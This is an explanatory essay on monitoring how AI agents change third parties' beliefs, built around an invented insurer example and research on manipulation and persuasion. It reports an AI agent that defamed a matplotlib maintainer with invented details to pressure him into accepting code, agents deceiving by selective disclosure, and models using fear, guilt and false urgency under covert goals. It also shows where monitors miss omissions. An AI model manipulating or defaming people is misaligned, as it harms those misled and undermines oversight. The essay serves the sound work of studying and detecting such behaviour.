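# Runtime monitoring of changes AI agents cause in other people's beliefs

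## What is to be monitored, and why beliefs are hard to observe

Runtime monitoring means watching a system while it operates, rather than testing it before release, and checking what happens against a rule. For AI agents, the rule usually concerns actions such as deleting files, running code or sending data outside a company. Agents also write to people, negotiate with them and advise them, which changes what they believe. Monitoring these changes at runtime means finding out whether the agent has given someone a belief that a safety rule is meant to prevent.

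An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts on the world, here mainly by sending messages. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A third party is anyone the agent affects other than its principal or developer. A person's belief state is what they believe and how confidently, written as a probability for each proposition. A monitor is a process that reads observations during deployment and reports whether a rule is intact, broken or still undecided.

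In an invented example with invented figures, an insurer uses an agent to explain refused claims to 40,000 claimants a month. The insurer is the principal and the claimants are third parties. All of them have a right to appeal, and the danger is that a claimant wrongly believes they cannot, misses the deadline and loses money the insurer owed them. Some claimants would make this mistake whatever the agent did. Even after a plain notice of the right to appeal, 10% of claimants, or 4,000 people a month, would wrongly think they cannot appeal.

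That last figure matters because mistaken claimants alone are not evidence against the agent. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK AI Security Institute, Gausen defines influence as convincing people to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. The quantity of interest is therefore the belief effect, which is the difference between what a person believes after the agent acted and what they would have believed under a stated alternative, such as the plain notice.

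### Hazards, controllers and feedback

Safety engineers have long written rules about states of the world as well as rules about what a machine may do. One method for deriving both is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is used in aviation, rail and defence. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) starts from losses, which are unacceptable losses of anything stakeholders value, such as lives, property, sensitive information or reputation. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. At a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard. Whether it kills anyone also depends on the wind and the location of the nearest city, which the plant's engineers don't control. The definition deliberately leaves out the cause, so a release is the same hazard whether a valve failed, an operator made a mistake or the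 software worked as specified.

A safety constraint can be written by inverting a hazard. If the hazard is that aircraft fly too close together, the constraint is that they keep the minimum separation. A second kind of constraint covers failures of the first. If aircraft do come too close, something must detect it and prevent a collision. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, write both kinds for AI agents working inside a company that develops frontier models. One of their constraints is that safeguards must match the deployed model's capabilities and autonomy at all times. This is an invariant, a condition that must hold at every moment of operation. It can fail without any bad action by the model, for example if the company installs a more capable model and leaves its oversight unchanged.

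The rest of the method concerns control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, issues control actions to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller's beliefs about the process, called its process model, link the feedback to the control actions. In lecture slides on the method, Thomas (2020) describes a pilot who believes that thrust is increasing, or will soon increase automatically, to match a climb. He gets too little feedback from the cockpit to correct this belief, and he pitches the nose up at low airspeed.

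A claimant is in much the same position as the pilot. The claimant's control action is to file an appeal, and most of their feedback about whether they can appeal comes from the agent's letter. Control in STPA does not imply obedience. For example, the claimant can misread a clear letter from the insurer.

Control actions are seldom unsafe in themselves. An automatic brake command is necessary on landing and dangerous during takeoff, so an analyst has to state the context in which it does harm. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways for a control action to cause a hazard:

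- the controller does not give it when the situation requires it;
- the controller gives it in a context where it does harm, or gives it with the wrong content;
- the controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- the controller stops it too soon or keeps it up too long, if the action is one that lasts.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies this list to an AI company where an agent of unknown trustworthiness runs research experiments on confidential code. The team in charge of the safeguards can shut the deployment down. It might fail to shut it down while the agent is sending code out of the company, or shut it down when nothing has leaked. It might also act after a delay, or leave the system off long after it has investigated and fixed the problem.

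For the insurer's agent, the relevant control action is telling a claimant about the right of appeal. The agent can omit the notice, state the wrong deadline in it, or send it after the deadline. Unlike a single letter, a notice on the insurer's website has a duration, so the insurer could also take it down while appeals are still open.

### Why rules about actions are not enough

Each of the four failures yields a rule about actions. Thomas (2020), an introduction to STPA, gives templates for these rules: the controller shall give a command when one condition holds, shall not give it when another holds, shall give it within a set number of seconds of some event, and shall stop giving it within a set number of seconds of another. It also gives higher-level constraints of a different form, such as that the controller shall not allow some state to arise.

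A program can check rules about actions before the action goes through, which is a large practical advantage. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) develop such rules for an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar and emails the other people invited. They count those people as indirect stakeholders, ask what each group values, and define a loss as a failure to protect one of those values. The user values privacy, so no email may contain details that its recipient is not entitled to see. The other attendees value timely notice, so the agent must send one email to every attendee directly after each change to an event. A component outside the agent intercepts each tool call and checks it before execution. They tested a formal model of the design by searching exhaustively through sequences of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules,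 the search quickly found private data leaking into an outside email, and with the rules it found no violation.

The insurer can adopt a rule of the same form, requiring the agent to include a plain notice of the right of appeal with every refusal. Even if the agent always follows this rule and adds nothing else that bears on appeals, about 4,000 claimants a month still think they cannot appeal, because the rule covers only what the agent sends and the hazard is what claimants conclude.

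Adding prohibitions to the list does not close this gap. Suppose the agent truthfully writes "our review is complete". A claimant who has dealt with insurers before understands that the company has finished its own work and that an appeal is the next step, but another claimant concludes that nothing further can happen. A ban on false statements would not prevent this misunderstanding, and a ban on the sentence itself would withhold useful news from the experienced claimant. The agent could also cause the same misunderstanding in other words ("this is our final position", "we have now closed your file"). A rule that accounted for context would have to include the reader's existing beliefs, which the insurer has no record of. Gausen makes the more general point that tests of a model's output alone can detect a persuasive argument, but that the argument's effect depends on who reads it, what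 that person already thought, how long the exchange has lasted and the setting.

These are reasons to apply the rule to the belief itself. In the insurer's case, the rule would be that no claimant with an open right of appeal shall come to believe that there is none. This is a hazard constraint, a rule that a dangerous state of the world must not occur, whatever action would cause it. It covers false sentences, true but misleading ones, omissions and badly timed letters, including those that nobody anticipated. But no log contains the claimant's belief. This problem hardly arises in Mylius's example, where the hazard is the agent's transmission of sensitive data to outsiders. The agent's own act causes that dangerous state, and a monitor on the network has at least a chance of detecting it.

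Leveson and Thomas might well object to calling a belief a hazard. They warn analysts not to confuse hazards with their causes, and they classify a controller's false beliefs as causes. On a strict reading, the hazard is that a claimant loses the right of appeal without having chosen to give it up, and the false belief is one possible cause. This definition has the advantage that missed deadlines are recorded, but it is of little use to a monitor, which could report the hazard only after the claimant had lost the right.

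Their other requirement, that hazards be states the system's designers have some control over, is harder to meet because the insurer only partly controls what claimants think. Taken literally, the constraint is violated 4,000 times a month even with the best notice the insurer can write. A workable version has to limit how many violations the agent adds to that number, and it is doubtful that any mechanism could enforce even this.

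### An agent that attacked a maintainer's reputation

In February 2026 an AI agent set out to change what people thought of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The AI Incident Database lists the incident as *Incident 1373*, dated 11 February. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun and ran on the free agent software OpenClaw, had submitted a change to matplotlib's code. According to Willison (2026), it was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue" that described a possible minor speedup. Shambaugh rejected the change because matplotlib requires a human who understands any new code to vouch for it.

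Shambaugh describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026). The agent went through his past contributions, searched the internet for personal information and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. The post presented some invented details as fact. Shambaugh thinks the purpose was to shame him into accepting the code.

The operator, the agent's principal, came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the project a social experiment and said that he gave the agent very little guidance, did not initiate the post and did not read it before publication. Shambaugh believes him on this, though the claim rests largely on the operator's word. The operator had also rotated the agent among models from several providers,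 so that no single company could see all of its activity. He was therefore the person best placed to monitor it, and he let it run for six more days after the post appeared.

The agent's post is public and obviously hostile, but its effect on readers' beliefs is unknown. In the follow-up to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent. These were more common where people had linked directly to the agent's post than where readers had come to his own account or the full discussion, and he concludes that the post was effective. The pattern does point that way, but it is one person's count, and people who comment are a small and unusual part of those who read. Some of them may also have disliked matplotlib's policy before they saw the post. In addition, the news site Ars Technica published, and then retracted,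 a story about the affair with quotations from Shambaugh that another AI system had made up. Anyone who came away that week with a false belief about him could have got it from either source.

### From message to belief to behaviour

The insurer's agent affects claimants through a chain of events. It writes a message, the claimant reads it and forms or changes a belief, the claimant may then appeal, and money may be paid. How much the insurer can observe differs greatly between these events. The delays below are rough figures for the invented case.

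| Link | What the insurer can observe | How late |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes a message | The full text | Before sending, while blocking is still possible |
| The claimant reads it | Delivery, and sometimes that someone opened the page; not attention or understanding | Minutes to weeks |
| The claimant comes to believe that no appeal exists | Nothing directly; replies and survey answers give indirect evidence | Days to weeks, and only for people who respond |
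| The claimant does not appeal | An appeal is visible on arrival; the absence of one is certain only at the deadline | The whole appeal period |
| The claimant loses money owed | Only what a fresh examination of the refused claim would reveal | Months, or never |

A proxy signal is anything observable that serves as evidence of a belief, and every usable observation in the table is one. The text is available earliest and in full, but it does not show how a given reader interpreted it. Behaviour is closer to the loss but also ambiguous. A claimant who does not appeal may have understood the letter and judged the sum too small to pursue, yet looks the same in the insurer's records as one who thought an appeal was impossible. A claimant who does appeal may also have thought it was impossible until a relative explained the procedure.

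The delays matter as much as the ambiguity. Carlucci and colleagues found that an otherwise valid control action can be ineffective if monitoring or intervention comes too late. They also list open questions in developers' published safeguards, including whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough given how fast agents act. The insurer's delays last weeks. A correction restores a claimant's choice to appeal if it arrives before the deadline, but may not if it arrives a day after. Meanwhile, the agent explains refusals to about 1,300 more claimants every day. If the first sign of a misleading phrase is a shortage of appeals at the deadline, the agent will have been using that phrase for an entire appeal period.

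## Stating which belief changes are hazardous

Agents change beliefs whenever they inform anyone. The insurer's agent is doing its job when it tells a claimant that the policy excludes flood damage. A safety rule therefore has to state which belief changes are dangerous and what to measure a change against. All figures for the insurer in this section are invented.

### The belief effect and the choice of alternative

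For a person *i* and a proposition *p*, let $b_i(p)$ be the probability that the person gives to *p*. The belief effect is

$$\Delta_i(p) = b_i(p \mid \text{agent}) - b_i(p \mid \text{alternative})$$

where both terms refer to the same moment, such as two weeks after the refusal. Let *p* be "I cannot appeal". If a claimant gives this a probability of 0.3 after the agent's letter, and would have given it 0.1 after a plain notice, the belief effect is +0.2. The 0.3 is a fact about the claimant, but the 0.1 describes her reaction to a notice she never received.

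Whether an agent makes a belief more or less common can depend on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose that after the agent's letters, 14% of claimants think they probably cannot appeal.

| Alternative to the agent | Claimants who would wrongly think they cannot appeal | Effect of the agent (percentage points) | Mistaken claimants per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact: the online account shows "refused" and nothing else | 35% | −21 | 8,400 fewer |
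| A human clerk writes the letter | 18% | −4 | 1,600 fewer |
| A plain notice of the right of appeal | 10% | +4 | 1,600 more |

The agent behaves identically in all three rows, but it greatly helps claimants when compared with silence and misinforms them when compared with the notice.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm against a default action, which anyone asking about harm has to specify. They define the harm of an action as the amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, or zero if they would not have been better off. In one of their examples, a patient dies after a doctor fails to give the treatment that clinical guidelines require. The default is the treatment, so the doctor may have harmed the patient. In another, a patient dies after a passing bystander does nothing. The bystander has no duty of care, so the default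 is doing nothing, and the same inaction counts as a failure to help but not as harm.

On this reasoning, the plain notice is the best alternative for the insurer, because the least the insurer owes claimants is to tell them about their right of appeal. The clerk is the right comparison for deciding whether to replace staff with the agent. Using the clerk as a safety standard, however, would oddly allow the agent to cause more errors if the staff wrote more carelessly.

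*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) rejects the seemingly simpler baseline of a person's earlier belief, such as what a claimant believed before the letter arrived. Its reason is that people change their minds anyway, often for the better, as when a news service keeps a reader informed. It adds that "the absence of the system" is ambiguous too. For a recommender system, which chooses what to show people online, it could mean random recommendations, a competitor's system or no platform at all. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used random recommendations as their approximation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

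Experimenters face the same choice of baseline. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), compared conversations with a model against static cards that also argued for one side. In the health tasks, a model given a persuasive goal but not instructed to manipulate strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. That result doesn't show that the model had less influence than no message would have had.

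### Four criteria

A belief change might count as hazardous because the belief is false, the change bypassed the person's reasoning, the change is too large for the evidence, or the change leads to harm. These criteria can conflict, as two messages from an insurer show. The first, "If you take us to court and lose, you may have to pay our legal costs," is true but frightening, and it doesn't mention that the insurer's own appeal procedure is free. The second says the northern office handled the claim, when the southern office did, which is false but harmless.

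Falsity is the easiest criterion for the insurer to apply, because the insurer can check the policy and the date to see whether a claimant can still appeal, and doesn't have to prove damage. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and treated inaccurate beliefs about reality as disempowering in themselves, separately from inauthentic value judgments or actions that go against a person's values.

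This criterion depends on whether the resulting belief is false, so it also covers true statements that mislead. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. The frightening message has a similar effect on a claimant who concludes that the free appeal could also cost money. The message is unobjectionable under this criterion if the claimant concludes only that going to court is risky. The harmless message is a harder case because it gives nearly every reader a false belief that nobody has reason to correct. The criterion also can't be applied when the records don't settle whether a belief is false, as with "my appeal would probably fail".

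The case for the bypassing criterion is that people are entitled to make up their own minds. If the agent scares a claimant into a correct belief, it has still treated her badly. But bypassing is hard to define, as Robert Noggle explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026). Read literally, the term covers things like subliminal advertising and hypnosis but leaves out most of what people call manipulation. Defining it as hidden influence leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which their targets can hardly miss. Extending it to every non-rational influence brings in graphic warnings about smoking, and even dressing up for a job interview. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

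Noggle's own 1996 account, one of several he discusses, is more useful for the frightening message. It defines manipulation as an attempt to make beliefs, emotions or attention fall short of their proper standards, for instance by causing fear that doesn't fit the situation or drawing too much attention to something of little relevance. A single warning about legal costs to a claimant who has threatened to sue would not be manipulative under this account, but repeating the warning in every letter to a claimant who has never mentioned a court would be.

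*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) counts an output as manipulative if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, does so by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the person's decision-making. The harmless message is a borderline case because it misrepresents information by naming the wrong office but hardly degrades any decision.

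Purpose complicates this criterion further. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that nudges someone to stand up. The nudge may serve the person's interests if their vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative if its main purpose is to satisfy an insurer's compliance requirement. A monitor that reads only the message could not tell these cases apart. It is also unclear what purpose to attribute to software. If the insurer rewards an agent for closing files quickly, the agent might settle on phrases that discourage appeals, even if nobody intended this. Noggle lists several replies, including that manipulation requires no intent and that a careless designer is enough. A hazard constraint can leave this question open because it applies whatever the cause.

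The criterion of excessive change can be made exact with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{message} \mid p)}{P(\text{message} \mid \text{not } p)}$$

Suppose a claimant gives a 10% probability (odds of 1 to 9) to "appealing could cost me money", and raises it to 50% (odds of 1 to 1) after the frightening message. She has reacted as if an insurer that charges for appeals were nine times as likely to send the message as one that doesn't. Both kinds of insurer might well send a warning about court costs, so she should have stayed near 10%. An agent could produce this overreaction through style alone. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that how detailed an AI's answer is and how confidently it is phrased can influence both which side people take and how strongly.

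But people depart from Bayes' rule even when nobody misleads them. *BASIL* (2025) cites experiments on base-rate neglect (giving too little weight to how common something was to begin with) and conservatism (revising a belief too little). A strict limit would therefore also flag many reactions to the plain notice.

A more serious objection is that the criterion fails to flag successful lies. If the agent falsely writes "you cannot appeal" to a claimant with good reason to trust the insurer, she is justified in becoming almost certain of it. Her belief changes no more than the evidence warrants, so the lie passes for the same reason the harmless message does.

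The insurer ultimately wants to prevent harm, and using harm as the criterion would let a monitor ignore mistaken beliefs about which office handled a claim, unless they led someone to send an appeal to the wrong office. But harm depends heavily on circumstances. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that persuading people to track calories can help one person reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight. Similarly, the frightening message may save one claimant from a hopeless lawsuit and make another give up a strong case. Using harm alone would also permit manipulation that benefits its target, and Noggle reports that few if any philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms the person.

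Harm also has more than one definition. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) measures it against a default level of well-being, while Richens and colleagues compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a misleading letter leads a claimant to accept half of what her insurer owes her. The letter harmed her by Richens and colleagues' definition, because she is worse off than she would have been after a plain notice. By the 2022 paper's definition, the answer depends on whether the default level is full payment or her position before she claimed.

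A combination of falsity and harm works best for the insurer. The insurer can use harm in advance to select the propositions on which a claimant's money depends. It can then judge each case by whether the claimant's new belief is false, without waiting for a loss.

### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, distinguish process harms from outcome harms. A process harm arises from the manipulation itself, which damages a person's capacity to decide for themselves, whatever they decide. An outcome harm arises from what the person ends up believing or doing. Manipulation always involves process harm and may also lead to outcome harm. Rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, involves no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm. For example, someone may respond to good arguments for a healthier diet by developing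 an eating disorder. El-Sayed and colleagues add that arguments in terminology the audience cannot understand don't count as rational persuasion. A notice of appeal rights in dense legal language could therefore be a process harm even if it were entirely true.

The idea of process harm rests on a common view in philosophy that manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning there is always some moral reason against it, though other reasons can outweigh it. One explanation, which Noggle takes from Claudia Mills, is that manipulators choose reasons for their effect, so a bad reason serves them as well as a good one. Shlomo Cohen disagrees, arguing that manipulation isn't even typically bad, since much of it eases social awkwardness. This is a fair objection to a general ban, but it does little to defend an insurer that frightens people out of claiming their money.

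El-Sayed and colleagues also have practical reasons for focusing on process. Outcomes have many other causes, and people agree more readily that manipulation is bad than that a particular outcome is. They expect manipulation to cause bad outcomes too, because it makes well-informed choices harder. Akbulut and colleagues later measured proxies for both process harm (the frequency of manipulative cues) and outcome harm (changes in belief and behaviour). They found that more frequent cues did not reliably lead to more change.

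The UK AI Security Institute's work starts from the outcome, and Gausen's definition of influence covers any method. Her team regards randomised trials with human participants as the gold standard for measuring influence, because researchers can change one feature of a model or its deployment and observe the effect on people. The insurer has a strong case for taking this approach, because its hazard is that claimants end up with mistaken beliefs, and a phrase like "our review is complete" can mislead them without containing any manipulative cue.

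However, the definition does not separate good influence from bad. In the table above, the plain notice lowers the share of mistaken claimants from 35% to 10%, so it counts as more influential than the agent. A trial can measure the size of an effect, but someone still has to decide whether the effect is hazardous. Trials also provide little evidence about a manipulative letter that the claimant happened to ignore, though sending it was still wrong under the process view.

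Sharma and colleagues studied records of chatbot conversations and distinguished a conversation's potential to distort beliefs from signs that it had done so. They rated the potential as severe in 0.076% of conversations and found signs of actual distortion in 0.048%. They think the second figure is probably too low, because people who act on a false belief may never return to the chatbot and mention it.

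### Propositions, limits, thresholds and time

A monitor cannot track everything a claimant believes, so the insurer has to choose in advance which beliefs to check for. A short list might contain "I cannot appeal", "the deadline has passed", "appealing costs money" and "appealing will raise my premium", all of them false for the claimants concerned. But the agent may create a harmful belief that nobody thought to list. For preferences, Carroll and colleagues instead list changes they trust to be safe and flag large departures from them, accepting that this will also penalise some harmless systems. The insurer could similarly flag any belief about appeals that is rare among readers of the plain notice, though staff would then have to look into many odd but innocent beliefs.

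A limit can apply to each person or to the group as a whole, and the two can give very different results. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Under either treatment 80% of patients survive, but the second kills some who would have lived without it, and they make up 10% of all patients.

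Similarly, the 14% whom the agent left mistaken could consist of the 10% whom the notice would also have left mistaken, plus another 4%. Or the agent could have corrected all of that 10% and misled a different 14%. It misled 1,600 people a month in the first case and 5,600 in the second, and the two percentages alone are not enough to tell which is true. Unlike a limit for each person, a group limit treats these cases as equal.

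The threshold matters because a small change in probability that crosses it can have greater consequences than a larger change that doesn't. A claimant who moves from 0.05 to 0.25 on "I cannot appeal" will probably still appeal, while one who moves from 0.45 to 0.55 may give up. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* therefore recommends recording whether a belief flipped, strengthened or weakened, as well as the size of the shift.

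Defining belief by behaviour would avoid a numerical threshold. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) takes such a definition from earlier work by Ward and colleagues, in which someone believes a proposition if they act as though they observe it to be true and would act differently if they observed it to be false. This definition suits the insurer's concern with lost appeals, but it cannot identify what a claimant believes if they would not appeal in any case. Defining belief as a probability above one half is cruder but applies to everyone.

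Finally, the rule needs a time window. Gausen notes that influence can build up over repeated exposure, so a survey the day after the first letter could miss the effect of later ones. It would also count mistakes that claimants soon correct by rereading the letter. A survey at the appeal deadline would be more complete but too late to help. If the insurer allows 60 days for an appeal, measuring on day 14 leaves more than six weeks for a correction.

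### Three constraints for the insurer

An individual constraint comes closest to the original aim: *no claimant with an open right of appeal shall think it more likely than not that they cannot appeal, if a plain notice would have left them thinking otherwise.* To check it, a monitor would have to know whether each claimant's right is still open, what the claimant believes, and what the same claimant would have believed after a plain notice. The insurer's records contain only the first, and even an honest answer from the claimant doesn't reveal the third. Deleting the comparison would remove the third requirement, but then even the plain notice would violate the constraint.

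A group constraint requires less information to monitor: *in any month, the share of claimants who think on day 14 that they cannot appeal shall be at most two percentage points higher with the agent than with the plain notice.* The monitor has to estimate two percentages, but doesn't need to know what any particular person believes. It could question a random sample of the agent's claimants and a holdout group of claimants randomly chosen to receive the notice instead. At 14% with the agent and 10% with the notice, the agent breaks the constraint. An agent that stayed within the limit could still add 800 mistaken claimants a month, and all of them might be people who read the agent's language poorly. The insurer could set separate limits for such groups, but would then need enough answers from each to estimate its percentages.

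A process constraint does not mention beliefs: *every refusal shall state the right of appeal, the deadline and the procedure in language the claimant can read, and no message shall misstate them or use unwarranted fear, guilt or urgency to discourage an appeal.* To check this, the monitor needs the full text of each message, the terms that apply to the claimant and the language the claimant reads. The insurer can have all of these before the message goes out. The monitor also needs a way to judge when fear is unwarranted. The warning about court costs could pass or fail depending on what the claimant had written before.

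## Checking what the agent writes

The agent's messages are the only signal the insurer has before a claimant's belief changes. The insurer can compare the agent's claims with its records, look for required facts that the agent left out, and have a language model label manipulative statements. It can also re-run the agent on the same file with one fact changed, which can reveal a slant that isn't visible in any single message. All figures for the insurer in this section are invented.

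### Claims and omissions

Comparing the agent's statements with records needs the least judgement. A program can extract statements from a refusal letter, such as the date of the decision, the clause that excludes the damage and the deadline for an appeal, and look up each one in the insurer's database. If the agent gives the deadline as 3 March and the database has 30 March, the monitor can stop the letter without predicting how the claimant would interpret it.

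An agent can mislead without writing anything false. *The Point of No Return* (2026) simulates used-car sales in which a language model plays a seller who knows of a car's defects and answers a buyer's questions about them. The seller often deceives without lying, by disclosing facts selectively, playing down a defect, or giving evasive reassurance. A program that looked only for false statements would let many of these answers through.

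Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *DECOR*, therefore run the comparison in the other direction, from the record to the message. One model splits the source material into single facts and gives each a weight: 1 for background, 2 for facts that affect how the reader interprets the message, and 3 for facts on which its conclusion depends. Another model then scores the message's treatment of each fact for omission, distortion, evasion and vagueness, from 0 (none) to 1 (severe). The average of these four scores is the fact's score $m_i$, and the score of the whole message is

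$$M = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of fact *i*. To test the method, Cai and colleagues took 600 answers that a model wrote in scenarios with some pressure to deceive, such as a financial adviser pushed to misstate risk, and had two experts label each one. They report that DECOR detected deception better than the other text-based methods they tried.

Averaging can hide a serious omission from the insurer. Suppose a file contains four facts: the exclusion of flood damage (weight 3), the right of appeal (3), the date of the damage (2) and the office that handled the claim (1). A letter that leaves out only the right of appeal scores 1 for omitting that fact and 0 for everything else. The average of that fact's four scores is 0.25, so the letter scores 3 × 0.25 / 9, or about 0.08 out of 1. The letter therefore looks nearly honest, though it creates exactly the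 danger the insurer wants to prevent. Using the highest of the four scores instead, which Cai and colleagues also tested, would raise the result only to 0.33. The insurer would do better to make the right of appeal a separate pass-or-fail test.

It can do this because its process constraint already lists what every refusal must contain. Without such a list, omissions are much harder to find. *RCMN* (2026) tested how well models could explain why a message misleads, given only its claim and some context. The models could often recover how readers would probably interpret the message, how emotional it was and what its author wanted. They were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, particularly when that depended on omitted information or on evidence outside the message. This is to be expected, since a letter that omits the right of appeal contains no sign that the right exists.

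A checklist also can't ensure that the reader notices a required fact. The agent could put the notice in one line on the third page, after two pages on how carefully the insurer reached its decision. The insurer can require the notice to come first, but that doesn't control what the rest of the letter suggests.

### Labelling manipulative statements

The insurer's process constraint also bans unwarranted fear, guilt and urgency. A monitor can't look these up in a database, so it has to judge the wording. At scale, this is usually done by having a second language model label each message. In a Google DeepMind study published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues tested how accurate such labels are and whether they predict changes in belief.

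The study had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, investment and health supplements. Participants gave their initial view on a scale from 0 to 100. They then either exchanged at least five messages with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or turned over a set of cards, with the model or the cards favouring one side. Afterwards they gave their view again, and the researchers offered them actions that appeared to have consequences. In the policy experiments, for example, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, as participants learned at the end.

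The model worked under one of two prompts. Both gave it a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy. One also told it to use specific manipulative cues, while the other told it not to deceive the participant or invent information. The researchers looked for eight cues:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning another group
- casting doubt on other people and institutions as sources of information
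- casting doubt on the person's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

On clear examples, which two to five outside academics had labelled for each cue, the labelling model gave the right answer in 94.8% of cases and found 93.8% of the cues. A second test set was harder because it came from replies that an earlier version of the model had flagged, so it had many borderline cases and no obvious negatives. The model's accuracy against human labellers on this set was only 57.3%.

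It isn't clear who was right about the hard cases. In a small sample, experts agreed with the model more than with laypeople, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's judgments reflect a more stable idea of manipulation. But this is weak evidence, because both levels of agreement were close to chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.15 with the model and −0.046 with the laypeople. Many of the insurer's difficult letters, such as the warning about court costs, would be borderline too.

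The researchers had validated the labelling model only on public policy conversations, so they counted cues only in those. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the prompt asked for manipulation, and in 8.8% when it gave only the covert goal. An agent with a goal may therefore use some pressure even if nobody asks for it. The rates with simulated participants were misleadingly high, at 64.5% and 22.3%. An insurer that tuned its monitor on simulated claimants could likewise misjudge how often its agent pressures real ones.

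The prompt that more than tripled these cues mostly did not have a clearly larger effect, which it should have had if the cues were what changed people's minds. The researchers compared the two prompts on four outcomes in each domain: whether people's initial view grew much stronger, whether they switched sides, and whether they took each of two actions. They found no significant difference in nine of the twelve comparisons. The table shows the three exceptions, with one of the public policy results for contrast.

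| Outcome | Asked to manipulate | Covert goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: initial view grew stronger | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Health: initial view grew stronger | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: switched sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Public policy: initial view grew stronger | 56% | 55% | 47% |

In all three exceptions, asking the model to manipulate made it more effective, so manipulation may sometimes work. However, nobody counted cues in the finance and health conversations, and the two prompts changed more than the cues. In the health experiments, participants rated the model that had been asked to manipulate as more knowledgeable and more helpful, which might explain its advantage just as well.

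Akbulut and colleagues also checked which cues were associated with which outcomes. People changed their beliefs less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those where the model maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. No cue was associated with what people did.

These are correlations, because the researchers randomised the prompt and not the individual cues. A model might appeal to fear when a participant is already resisting, and the resistance would then explain both the appeal and the lack of change. The result doesn't show that frightening people backfires. Cues could still serve as a monitor's proxy signal for belief if they predicted belief change, whatever the cause, but here they predicted it poorly. The labels are still useful for enforcing the process constraint, which forbids frightening claimants whether or not this changes their beliefs.

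### Persuasion with dense facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, suggests why a search for emotional pressure finds so little. It reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Nineteen language models tried to persuade participants on 707 political issues, in conversations averaging about nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation. In each conversation, the model followed a randomly chosen strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or providing facts and evidence.

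Using facts was the most persuasive strategy. Models that did so moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models that made moral appeals moved opinions by less than 8.3 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common worry about AI persuasion, added less than half a point.

The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between the experimental conditions. This evidence is again partly correlational, because they did not randomise the number of claims directly. It is more convincing than the correlations for single cues, because several separate ways of making models more persuasive also increased the number of claims. For instance, the researchers trained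 a second model to pick the most persuasive of several draft replies, which increased both persuasion and the number of claims for open models.

More claims also meant more errors. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when the prompt asked for facts. The errors don't seem to be what persuaded people, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

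A month after participants had talked with GPT-4o, 36% of the original effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. The insurer's claimants have 60 days to appeal, so an effect that faded at this rate would still be noticeable halfway through. The effect may fade differently for claimants, though, because they can check on the insurer's website whether an appeal is possible, while a political opinion has no official answer to check.

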